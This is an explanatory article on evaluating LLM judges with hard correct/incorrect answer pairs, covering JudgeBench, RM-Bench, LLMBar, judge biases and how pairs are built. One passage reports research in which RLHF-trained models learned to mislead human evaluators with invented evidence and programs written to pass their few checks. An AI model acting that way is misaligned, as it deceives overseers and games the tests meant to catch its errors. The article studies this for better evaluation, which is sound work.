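# Testing LLM judges with hard pairs of correct and incorrect answers

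## What LLM judges do and why agreement with people was not a sufficient test

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, used to assess answers. The answers usually come from other language models. Most often, the judge receives a question, two answers labelled A and B, and a paragraph of instructions. It returns a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or, if the instructions allow it, a tie.

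*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that gave the practice its name, includes an example of the method's limits. The judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It compared two answers to a question about how much Benjamin pays for five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Answer A gave $115 and answer B gave $295. GPT-4 worked out the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90), but added them up to $295 and chose B. The correct total is $280, so both answers were wrong.

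Developers use LLM judges because human assessors are slow and expensive. Judges rank models against each other, provide the training signal for a model, and pick the best of N answers that a model has sampled for the same question (best-of-N selection). The harm from a wrong verdict depends on the use. In a ranking, errors may average out over many questions, unless they all favor the same side. In training, a wrong verdict teaches the model something false, and in best-of-N selection it gives the user a wrong answer. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb, such as combining verdicts from several prompts.

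### Kinds of judge

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, sorts judges by how they are built. A prompted judge is an ordinary LLM given only instructions. A fine-tuned judge has had further training on examples of judgments from crowdworkers or from a stronger model such as GPT-4. These judges tend to do well on the usual benchmarks but often struggle with unfamiliar tasks. A multi-agent judge combines several LLMs. In ChatEval, for instance, the LLMs debate before settling on a verdict, which takes much more computing.

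Reward models also compare answers. A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and the higher-scoring answer counts as the preferred one. Developers train most reward models on records of human preference and use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage that pushes a chatbot towards answers people like. Because a reward model scores each answer separately, the order of the answers cannot affect its scores, whereas order strongly affects the verdicts of a pairwise judge.

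### Three biases

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had one model answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed the judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, did so in 23.8% and chose the first answer both times in 75.0%. The test was hard, because even people could not always tell the answers apart, but it still shows why a single verdict in one order is poor evidence.

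Length bias is a preference for the longer answer when the extra length adds nothing. The same researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers written by itself or by a related model, has been harder to measure. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* counts it only when a model scores its own output higher although human annotators find the quality equal, and reports that the bias grows with a model's ability to recognise its own text. The size of the bias varies widely between judges. On the ArenaHard benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that, relative to other judges, some judges underrated their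 own answers by 38% and others overrated them by as much as 90%. Arena, a company that ranks models by public vote, reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026) that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

A strong model that favours its own answers may not be biased, because its answers may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that earlier studies could not easily settle this because they relied mainly on subjective tasks. Comparing the judge's choices with human opinion doesn't solve the problem, since people may also be wrong about quality. But when a question has a checkable answer, a judge that picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one has clearly made a mistake.

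### Validation by human votes

The first large tests of LLM judges had no such answers to use. To test whether GPT-4 could replace human voters, Zheng and colleagues built two sources of votes. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to these questions and cast about 3,000 votes. Chatbot Arena, the forerunner of Arena's present website, was a public site where visitors asked two anonymous models a question and voted for the response they preferred. Agreement here means the chance that two randomly chosen judges, say GPT-4 and one human, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

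| Who agrees with whom | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the human experts, MT-Bench | 85% | 66% |
| Human experts among themselves, MT-Bench | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and the public, Chatbot Arena | 87% | 64% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. This was good evidence for the study's purpose, and it did much to make the method respectable. But the researchers counted a verdict that flipped with the order of the answers as a tie, so the 85% leaves out the cases where GPT-4 contradicted itself and is based on only 859 of 1,343 votes. Agreement also approached 100% when one of the two models being compared was much better, but fell to about 70% when they were close, which is when people choosing between good models need help.

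When a human voter disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. It may, but without a record of which answer was right, nobody can tell how many of those voters GPT-4 had corrected and how many it had merely persuaded.

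### When the voters cannot tell

Agreement with people is a test of correctness only if the people know which answer is correct. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well ordinary ratings reflect errors. One group of crowdworkers marked specific faults in model outputs, and a separate group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it far less. The researchers then told the models to write either cautiously or with great authority, and compared the crowdworkers' fault-marking with their own careful annotation of a subset. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the text sounded confident. The researchers acknowledge that they were the "expert" annotators, so the exact size of the gap deserves some caution.

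A later experiment had more reliable labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. Those judging programs had Python experience and could run the code. Several readers working without a time limit provided the correct answers for the passages, and the programs were checked with an average of 34 unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output) per problem. When the models had not yet been trained with RLHF, evaluators were wrong about 31% of the time on programs and 41% to 43% on passages. RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators' error rates rose to 46% on programs and 48% to 59% on passages. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence,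 and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

The evaluators in that study graded single outputs instead of comparing pairs, and the models were small. Even so, an LLM judge that agreed perfectly with those evaluators would have been wrong as often as they were, which on some of the material was more often than a coin flip would have been.

The organisations that collect votes now also distinguish preference from correctness. *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of about 12,000 votes on models with web search, does not treat the preferred response as the correct one. It reports that experts agreed with users on 68% of a small sample, excluding ties, and that the number of citations in a response influences the vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) says the ranking of Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, measures preference and does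 not directly measure factual accuracy.

The largest check is Arena's own *Factuality in the Arena* (2026). The company extracted more than two million claims from responses in its contests and had AI search agents estimate whether each one was true. Preference and factuality scores were only weakly correlated, which Arena called "largely orthogonal", and most of the models that voters liked best did worse as factuality was given more weight. The checking was automatic, so its errors also affect the result, though Arena calibrated the estimates against verified annotations.

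### What should count as better

Tan and colleagues define the better answer by three principles, applied in a fixed order, rather than by votes. An answer must first follow the instruction. Among answers that do, the factually and logically correct one is better. Style, meaning how well the presentation suits the reader's taste, matters only when answers are equal on the first two principles. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" "Barcelona" is a better reply than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question. "Madrid" is better than both, however curtly it is put. Wording matters only between two replies that both name Madrid.

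The order is strict, so good style cannot make up for an error. Arena's new ranking instead gives factuality a default weight of 25% and human preference the rest, so an appealing style can offset some inaccuracy. Arena defends rewarding style because clear communication is part of a chatbot's purpose, and worries only that style may hide errors. This compromise seems fair for open conversation, but it is hard to see its purpose for arithmetic or code.

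Much real judging, however, has no single right answer. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50,013 pairs of responses and had 21 LLM judges compare them, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and level of detail. On one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split eight to eleven over which was better. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict rated plan A more insightful. The judges weighted these qualities differently, and no answer key could settle which weighting was right. Across the whole collection, excluding two judges with severe position bias, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of single-quality comparisons.

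The objection is sound, but the same data show its limit. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time, and on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Random answers would have given 50%. The judges often disagreed about correctness, even though outside evidence can often settle such disputes.

Hard pairs test that part of the work. A hard pair consists of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, built so that the incorrect one is difficult to spot. A judge's score on these pairs measures how often it picks the correct answer when there is one. The score doesn't measure how well the judge chooses between workout plans, or whether it can assess tone, tact or originality. Because every hard pair contains a correct answer, the score also doesn't show what the judge will do when both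 answers are wrong, as they were in Benjamin's bookshop.

### Swayed by style, or unable to verify

One reason a judge can get a hard pair wrong is that it is swayed by style, and the wrong answer is longer, better laid out or more confident. Cao and colleagues used judges' verdicts to infer how much weight each judge gives each quality. They found that Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. These weights describe the model's behaviour, not its inner workings, but a judge like this could reject a correct answer even after identifying it as correct.

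The judge may also be unable to verify the content. Two answers can look equally good and differ only in one step of a proof or one line of a program, which the judge misses. This can happen even when the judge can solve the problem itself. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 Benjamin's sum with no answers attached, it got $280, but when shown two wrong totals, it accepted one of them. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first cut this to 6, although it often copied the mistake it had just read into its own solution. When the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then showed it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3. Twenty cases are very few, but the answers being judged, and therefore their style, stayed the same throughout, so better checking is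 the most likely reason for the improvement.

An overall accuracy figure combines these failures, so testers have to choose pairs that separate them. If both answers come from the same model, they are similar in style and length, so the judge's errors point mainly to weak verification. To detect a judge that is swayed by style, testers must vary style independently of correctness, so that the polished answer is wrong in some pairs.

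## Building pairs from one model's correct and incorrect answers

Both answers in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model. One of the benchmark's questions asks how many bits a noisy channel can carry, given a cap on the power of its output. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the correct answer, 0.5 bits, on one attempt and 0.7925 bits on another. The wrong answer applies the cap to the signal alone, although the output also includes the noise. Both answers put numbers into the standard capacity formula and state a result, so a judge has to notice the misread cap to tell them apart.

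Tan and colleagues built the benchmark on the assumption that if a model cannot answer a question reliably, it will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. If so, pairing a model's correct and incorrect answers to such a question is a good way to create hard pairs.

### From a question to a pair

The procedure starts with questions whose answers a program can check, so the labels don't depend on opinion. The questions are hard enough that a strong model gets some wrong. Tan and colleagues used three sources. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines, each with up to ten options. LiveBench has logic puzzles and competition mathematics, with new questions added every month so that they are less likely to be in a model's training data. LiveCodeBench has more than 300 problems from programming contests.

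One strong model, the generator, then answers each question k times. The answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. Because one model writes both answers in a pair, their style is similar and a judge's preference for its own writing can't decide between them. The automatic checker grades every answer, and the researchers keep only the questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

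Before pairing the answers, the researchers remove those that failed only on format. On MMLU-Pro, the model had to finish by writing its chosen letter five times, and the checker searched for that string. On a question about which muscle is most active when the jaw moves to the right, GPT-4o correctly chose option I but wrote "IIIIi", so the checker found no match. If this answer had been used as the incorrect one in a pair, the judge would have compared two correct answers and could have picked the one labeled correct by noticing the typo.

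To prevent this, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each MMLU-Pro and LiveBench answer with the recorded solution, ignoring format. Tan and colleagues dropped every answer on which the program and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. The two agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's 7,000 answers to MMLU-Pro questions, so this step removed about 160 of them. It cannot catch errors in the recorded solutions, because GPT-4o-mini assumed they were correct. JudgeBench inherits such errors from its sources. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports that this problem is common.

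Finally, Tan and colleagues pair a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The pairs from GPT-4o form the main benchmark. The researchers made a second set with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see how much the choice of generator matters.

| Category | Source | Pairs from GPT-4o | Pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 154 | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench | 98 | 51 |
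| Mathematics | LiveBench | 56 | 34 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 42 | 31 |
| Total | | 350 | 270 |

### Which questions survive

Suppose the generator answers a question correctly with probability p, and its k answers are independent. All of them are right with probability p^k, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. Every other outcome gives a mixed set, so

P(mixed set) = 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

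The 7,000 answers covered 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, so k = 5. The chance of a mixed set is then 0.94 at p = 0.5, 0.41 at p = 0.9 and 0.05 at p = 0.99. A question that the generator gets right half the time is therefore about 19 times as likely to be kept as one that it gets right 99% of the time.

The 1,400 questions were a random draw of 100 from each discipline. GPT-4o gave both correct and incorrect answers to 347 of them, or 25%. It must have been consistently right or consistently wrong on most questions, because a chance of success near one half would nearly always have produced a mix. Tan and colleagues then picked 11 pairs at random from each discipline, which gives the 154 knowledge pairs. Taking the same number from each keeps the disciplines in which GPT-4o is least reliable from dominating the set.

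The formula gives the same result when success and failure are swapped, so p = 0.1 also gives 0.41. This is a problem for multiple-choice questions with ten options, because blind guessing succeeds one time in ten, and the model was told to take its best guess if it could not determine the answer. Some "correct" answers may therefore have reached the right letter through bad reasoning. A judge that rejects such an answer for its reasoning is marked wrong, even though its criticism is sound. This is less of a problem for programs, since code rarely passes a good set of tests by luck.

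Human readers can remove some of these cases. In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026), which describes a benchmark of paired answers to questions about videos, three annotators looked for conflicts between an answer's reasoning and its result. One objection was enough to discard a pair. The review reduced 2,450 pairs to 2,100, and one in seven is a large share to remove from a set that had already passed an answer check. The rate for exam questions may be quite different, but a tester who relies on final answers alone should read a sample of the answers marked correct.

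### Length and size

The correct answers in JudgeBench average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the incorrect ones 561, so length bias should help a judge little. The two answers in a pair can still differ in length, because a long correct answer in one pair can offset a long incorrect answer in another. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* is stricter and requires the longer answer in each pair to be less than 25% longer than the shorter one, so a 400-word answer cannot be paired with a 500-word one. Testers could easily add this rule to the JudgeBench procedure, but they would lose some pairs.

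Tan and colleagues tested whether 154 knowledge pairs were enough by expanding the set to 770 and running six judges on both versions. The judges ranked in the same order, and no score changed by more than 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that large differences between judges are reliable, but some small ones mean little. On the original pairs, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, beat GPT-4o by 51.3% to 50.6%, a margin of one pair. On the larger set, the margin was six points. In coding, where JudgeBench has only 42 pairs, one verdict changes a judge's score by 2.4 points.

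### One generator or several

Tan and colleagues took both answers in each pair from the same model. They decided against pairing one model's correct answer with another's mistake, which would have been easier, because a weaker model's errors may be too obvious, judges may go by differences in style, and a judge may favor its own answers.

Suppose a strong model answers each question correctly with probability 0.99 and a weaker one with probability 0.5, and we take one answer from each. Half the questions then yield a pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, compared with 5% when the strong model answers five times alone. But the strong model wrote the correct answer in 99% of the two-model pairs, so a judge that recognised its style could score 99% without checking whether either answer was correct.

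The mathematics pairs in RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models, have a related weakness because people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. *AceMath* (2024) notes that the human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, and suggests that this may partly explain why reward models score above 95% on these pairs. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also mentions solution length as a concern, since the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps.

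RewardMATH, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues (2024), replaces the human solution with a GPT-4 rewrite and sets it against nine incorrect solutions from various models. According to *AceMath*, most reward models pick the correct solution at most about 30% of the time. Some of that drop comes from the number of answers rather than the change of style, because choosing one answer out of ten is harder than choosing one out of two. A reward model that won 87.5% of its two-way comparisons would beat all nine incorrect solutions only about 30% of the time if the comparisons were independent (0.875⁹ ≈ 0.30).

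*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by keeping the number of answers at two. It uses both same-model and cross-model pairs, built from questions that combine text and images. The paper tested 20 judges, counting a model with and without extended thinking as two. With short answers, all 20 did better on cross-model pairs, by about 10 points on average. The best judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 87.2% on cross-model pairs and 73.6% on same-model pairs. With long answers, only 14 did better on cross-model pairs, and the average gap was about one point. Only two models wrote the long answers, so perhaps their styles differed less.

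With short answers, the cross-model pairs were the easier ones to judge. Chen and colleagues regard these pairs as a test of whether a judge can cope with unfamiliar styles, but if varied style were mainly an obstacle, the pairs should have been harder. The result fits the objections to mixed sampling much better, although the experiment cannot show which objection is right. Judges may have recognised the better model's writing or found the weaker model's mistakes easier to spot.

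Sampling from several models can still be useful. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* used five to get varied reasoning styles, and a tester may need more than one when a single model yields too few pairs. Each model should then supply correct answers about as often as incorrect ones. Otherwise a judge can score well by favoring the model that is more often correct.

### What a failure on a same-model pair means

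A judge that attends only to polish would do no better than guessing on same-model pairs, because the more polished answer is correct about half the time. Its preference for polish doesn't favor wrong answers, so it fails because it hasn't checked the content. A judge that checks content well but would choose a wrong answer if it were much more polished would still pass, because same-model pairs rarely contain such an answer. A low score therefore suggests weak verification, but a high score doesn't show whether the judge would reject a better-written error.

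This reasoning depends on the two answers closely matching in style, which coming from the same model does not guarantee. A model might hedge more, or return to earlier steps more often, when its solution is going wrong. Tan and colleagues measured only length. Testers can look for other shortcuts by applying crude rules, such as always choosing the answer with more headings or fewer expressions of doubt. If one of these rules picks the correct answer much more than half the time, a judge could be using it too.

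### The effect of the generator

A model that generates all the answer pairs is at a disadvantage when it judges them, because every pair comes from a question it answers unreliably. The two JudgeBench sets show how large this disadvantage can be.

| Judge | Score on GPT-4o's pairs | Score on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

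Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.5 points lower on pairs of its own answers than on pairs of GPT-4o's. Its score could fall below 50% without it favouring the wrong answers, because Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as errors. The larger share of knowledge questions in Claude's pairs explains almost none of the drop, since reweighting its category scores on GPT-4o's pairs to match that mix of questions gives 63.8%. Self-preference doesn't explain the drop either, because Claude wrote both answers in each of its own pairs.

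GPT-4o did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, so the disadvantage of judging one's own pairs cannot fully explain the results. Tan and colleagues conclude that Claude, the stronger reasoner, also produced pairs that were harder in general. Together, the two effects reverse the ranking, with Claude leading GPT-4o by almost eight points on GPT-4o's pairs and trailing it by nine on Claude's. The gaps between other models were similar on both sets. A set from one generator can therefore be used to rank other judges, but not to rank the generator fairly against them. Testers should leave the generator out of the ranking or report results for pairs from at least two generators.

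Larger experiments confirm that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then grade answers from all 15, one answer at a time. For a fair comparison, they measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. Nearly all the graders showed the same pattern in all three fields.

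The likely reason is the kind of mistake that strong models make. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak models contradicted themselves, while strong models overlooked something early, such as one of the possible cases, and then reasoned consistently from there. An independent LLM found fewer surface errors in stronger generators' solutions, but it may have undercounted them if it had trouble seeing strong models' mistakes. The examples still suggest why these mistakes make hard pairs, since a judge that finds nothing wrong with either answer can only guess.

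A model sometimes has more trouble finding another model's mistakes than its own. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, compared how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and each other's work. All three caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini both did worst at detecting errors in Gemini's solutions.

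### When the generator solves nearly everything

The best judges can now usually tell GPT-4o's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Cao and colleagues report a score as high as 93.5% on JudgeBench, for the open model Kimi-K3. Repeating the procedure with a stronger generator is the obvious response, but it produces fewer mixed sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave mixed sets on only 233 of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 347 for GPT-4o, and it also yielded fewer pairs in reasoning, mathematics and coding.

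Testers can compensate by sampling more answers. At p = 0.99, the generator needs about 100 attempts to produce one usable mistake. That much sampling may be feasible, but the resulting pairs are probably not very hard. A model that solves a question 99 times in 100 can usually find the correct answer in the pair by solving the question again, and so can any other judge of similar ability. The method depends on the generator being unreliable, and more sampling produces more pairs without changing how reliable it is.

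Grading errors also matter more when the generator rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the checker wrongly fails one correct answer in 200, roughly the rate at which the program and GPT-4o-mini disagreed about Claude's MMLU-Pro answers. If the generator is right half the time, only about 0.5% of the failed answers are really correct. If it is right 99% of the time, 33% are. The format check is therefore essential with a generator that rarely fails, even though it seems like a minor refinement with GPT-4o.

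Faulty questions become more common for a similar reason. Suppose 2% of the questions have two defensible answers, and the generator gives each of them half the time. Suppose it also answers each of the other questions correctly 99% of the time. With five answers per question, the faulty 2% would make up 28% of the mixed sets. A tester who uses a stronger generator on an old question set therefore needs to inspect the surviving questions much more closely than Tan and colleagues had to.

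A weaker generator would produce plenty of wrong answers, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that they would be easy to detect. Planted errors also seem easy to detect. Chen and colleagues took fairly easy visual questions that several models had answered correctly, and used a prompt to insert one flaw into the reasoning without changing the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the version without the flaw in 92% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of flaw. On same-model pairs with natural mistakes, it scored 70% with long answers and 74% with short ones. The easier questions account for some of this difference, so it doesn't prove that planted errors are always easy to find.

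The remaining option is to use harder questions, which bring p back towards the middle. Some very difficult problems still have a single numerical answer that a program can check. Others, including the open-ended ones in *Hard2Verify*, require an argument, and checking the final answer doesn't show whether the argument is sound. For those problems, testers need a reliable way to grade the reasoning before they can build any pairs.

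## Building pairs that set correctness against style

Same-model pairs rarely contain a wrong answer that is much better written than the right one, so testers have to construct such pairs to see how a judge handles them. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the false sentence's score to 4.66, higher than the correct sentence's.

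Testers can either collect wrong answers that happen to look better than the right ones or write both answers in several styles and compare every combination. The choice affects how to interpret a low score.

### A polished answer to a different instruction

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, collected 419 pairs for the LLMBar benchmark. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it. Tan and colleagues later ranked following the instruction above correctness in their principles for JudgeBench.

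The largest group, with 134 pairs, uses neighbouring instructions. The researchers took an instruction and searched the same dataset for the most similar one that still differed enough in meaning. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered its neighbour. One original instruction was to calculate the surface area of a cube with side 4, and its neighbour was a question about how to calculate a cube's surface area. The weak model answered "144", which the researchers corrected to 96. The final pair consists of "96", with no explanation, and a fluent explanation that ends with the formula 6s² and never gives the number.

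Many candidate pairs were too easy, so the researchers showed each one to four judges based on ChatGPT, with the answers in both orders. They discarded a pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then read the remaining pairs, since the two instructions can be so similar that the "wrong" answer is also a good answer to the original instruction.

Three smaller groups also contain attractive wrong answers. For one, GPT-4 altered the instruction (for example, a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" became one about "bigger fish to fry") and ChatGPT answered the altered version. For another, GPT-4 had to write an answer that seemed helpful but wasn't. This group is small because GPT-4 usually wrote a correct answer or an obviously bad one instead. The researchers wrote the third group themselves.

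For comparison, LLMBar also has 100 "natural" pairs from existing preference data. Zeng and colleagues edited or dropped pairs in which neither answer was objectively better. In one such pair, the instruction was to write any yes-or-no question, and the two answers were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?"

| Group | Pairs | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
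| Natural | 100 | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Neighbouring instruction | 134 | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Instruction altered by GPT-4 | 92 | 76.6% | 89.7% |
| Unhelpful answer by GPT-4 | 47 | 76.6% | 72.3% |
| Written by the researchers | 46 | 75.0% | 83.7% |

These scores average the two orders. The fuller prompt gives GPT-4 rules for judging and has it write its own answer, along with a few questions specific to the instruction, before it compares the pair. People found the task much easier. When pairs of researchers who had not built the benchmark judged a sample of 80 items, they agreed on 75.

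The rules alone raised GPT-4's score on neighbouring instructions from 64.2% to 78.7%. They told it to prioritise following the instruction and to mark down answers containing more or less than was asked for. The rules added no information about cubes or idioms, so GPT-4 could probably already detect the difference in many of these pairs but had given it too little weight. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict, with the same rules, lowered the average over the four adversarial groups from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations were often biased further towards the polished answer.

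ChatGPT scored 17.9% on the neighbour pairs, but the researchers had selected those pairs because they fooled judges based on ChatGPT. A reward model trained on human preferences gives better evidence because it wasn't used in the filtering. It scored 70.0% on natural pairs and 38.1% on neighbour pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Current judges still differ in accuracy on these pairs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities without written reasoning. JEV matched GPT-6 Astra on LLMBar's natural pairs but trailed it by 18.2 points on the neighbour pairs, so JEV got at most 81.8% of those right.

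In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the more attractive answer is nearly always the wrong one, so a judge that preferred short, plain answers would score well without reading the instruction. In the neighbour pairs, the correct answer usually comes from a weaker writer than the wrong one, so a judge's score depends partly on how it reacts to the two writers. To separate style from correctness, testers also need pairs in which the correct answer is the more attractive one.

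### Planted errors and sampled errors

RM-Bench provides both kinds of pair. Liu and colleagues designed it for reward models, but an LLM judge can compare the same answers. The benchmark covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. For the safety questions, a correct answer is one that rightly helps or refuses.

Chat questions rarely have an answer that a program can check. Liu and colleagues therefore started with a GPT-4o answer and planted an error in it. Their prompt contained 23 worked examples of how to corrupt a sentence. In one, a correct statement that the knee has two cruciate ligaments became a claim that it has three, including a middle one. The model then had to describe an error for the new answer, insert it and list the words that carried it. Human annotators checked that the original was accurate and that the corrupted version contained an error.

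For code and mathematics, the researchers paired correct and incorrect GPT-4o samples, much as in JudgeBench. One coding task was to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The incorrect program uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. It comes with the false explanation that this function rounds halves away from zero. A judge has to know how Python rounds, or work through the example, to notice the error.

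Testers can plant a factual error in an answer when sampling and automatic checking can't easily supply one. Because they know where the error is, they can also check whether the judge's explanation mentions it. A judge that picks the correct answer for an unrelated reason would fail this check.

The disadvantage is that a planted error may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. The worked examples include a claim that the Amazon rainforest covers parts of Mexico, which most judges would catch. Chen and colleagues' results on visual questions, described earlier, also suggest that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. RM-Bench weakly supports this. When the two answers shared a style, the reward model with the best overall score in 2024 got 80.0% of chat pairs right and 65.9% of mathematics pairs. The subjects differ as well as the errors, so we can't tell how much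 of the gap comes from planting.

Corrupting an answer can also change more than the intended fact. In the detailed answers about Schrödinger's cat, the correct version gives the date of the thought experiment and the corrupted version omits it. Across the chat questions, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens, about 16% more than the 351 of the detailed correct ones. A judge that favors longer answers is therefore at a disadvantage in chat even when both answers nominally have the same style. In code and mathematics, where both answers come from ordinary sampling, the average lengths differ by no more than about 3%.

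Anyone comparing new chat scores with the original ones should also check the dataset version. Liu and colleagues report 183 chat questions in their text but 129 in their dataset table. Their published chat scores are consistent with 183 questions. *AdaJudge* (2026), a later paper on reward models, reports about 1,330 questions for the whole benchmark, which is consistent with 129 chat questions.

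### Three styles and nine comparisons

For each question, Liu and colleagues produced the correct and the incorrect answer in three styles. The most elaborate was GPT-4o's usual output, which was detailed and used Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type). They then had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarise that text to make a concise one. Each question therefore has three correct and three incorrect answers, which form nine correct-incorrect pairs.

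The table shows how a judge's results on these pairs fit into a grid. All the numbers are invented.

| Correct answer's style | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 74% | 52% | 45% |
| Detailed | 88% | 76% | 65% |
| Detailed with Markdown | 93% | 86% | 78% |

On the diagonal, both answers have the same style. Averaging these cells gives the normal accuracy, (74 + 76 + 78) / 3 = 76%. Above the diagonal, the wrong answer is more elaborate, and the average is the hard accuracy, (52 + 45 + 65) / 3 = 54%. Below the diagonal, the correct answer is more elaborate, and the average is the easy accuracy, (88 + 93 + 86) / 3 = 89%.

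This invented judge loses 22 points when style favours the wrong answer and gains 13 when style favours the correct one. Single cells give a rough idea of which feature matters. With a concise correct answer, accuracy falls from 74% to 52% when the wrong answer is made more detailed but not formatted. With a detailed correct answer, it falls from 76% to 65% when Markdown is added to the wrong answer. Length seems to affect this judge more than formatting does, although adding Markdown usually makes an answer somewhat longer.

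A simple model shows what the drop from normal to hard measures. Let m be the judge's margin for the correct answer when both answers have the same style, and let b be a fixed bonus that it gives to the more elaborate answer. Assume for now that b is positive and that the judge picks whichever answer has the higher total. Then:

- normal accuracy = P(m > 0)
- hard accuracy = P(m > b)
- easy accuracy = P(m > −b)
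- normal − hard = P(0 < m ≤ b)

The drop is therefore the share of pairs that the judge would get right on content but gets wrong because of style. In the Schrödinger example, the margin for content was 0.01 and the bonus for the extra clause was 0.19, so the true sentence scored lower.

The size of the drop depends on the judge's margins as well as its style bonus. If two judges give Markdown the same bonus, the one that is better at finding errors will have wider margins and lose fewer pairs. The drop is therefore a good measure of how often style changes a verdict, but not of how strongly a judge favors style. It also has to be read alongside normal accuracy, because a judge that got every pair wrong would show no drop.

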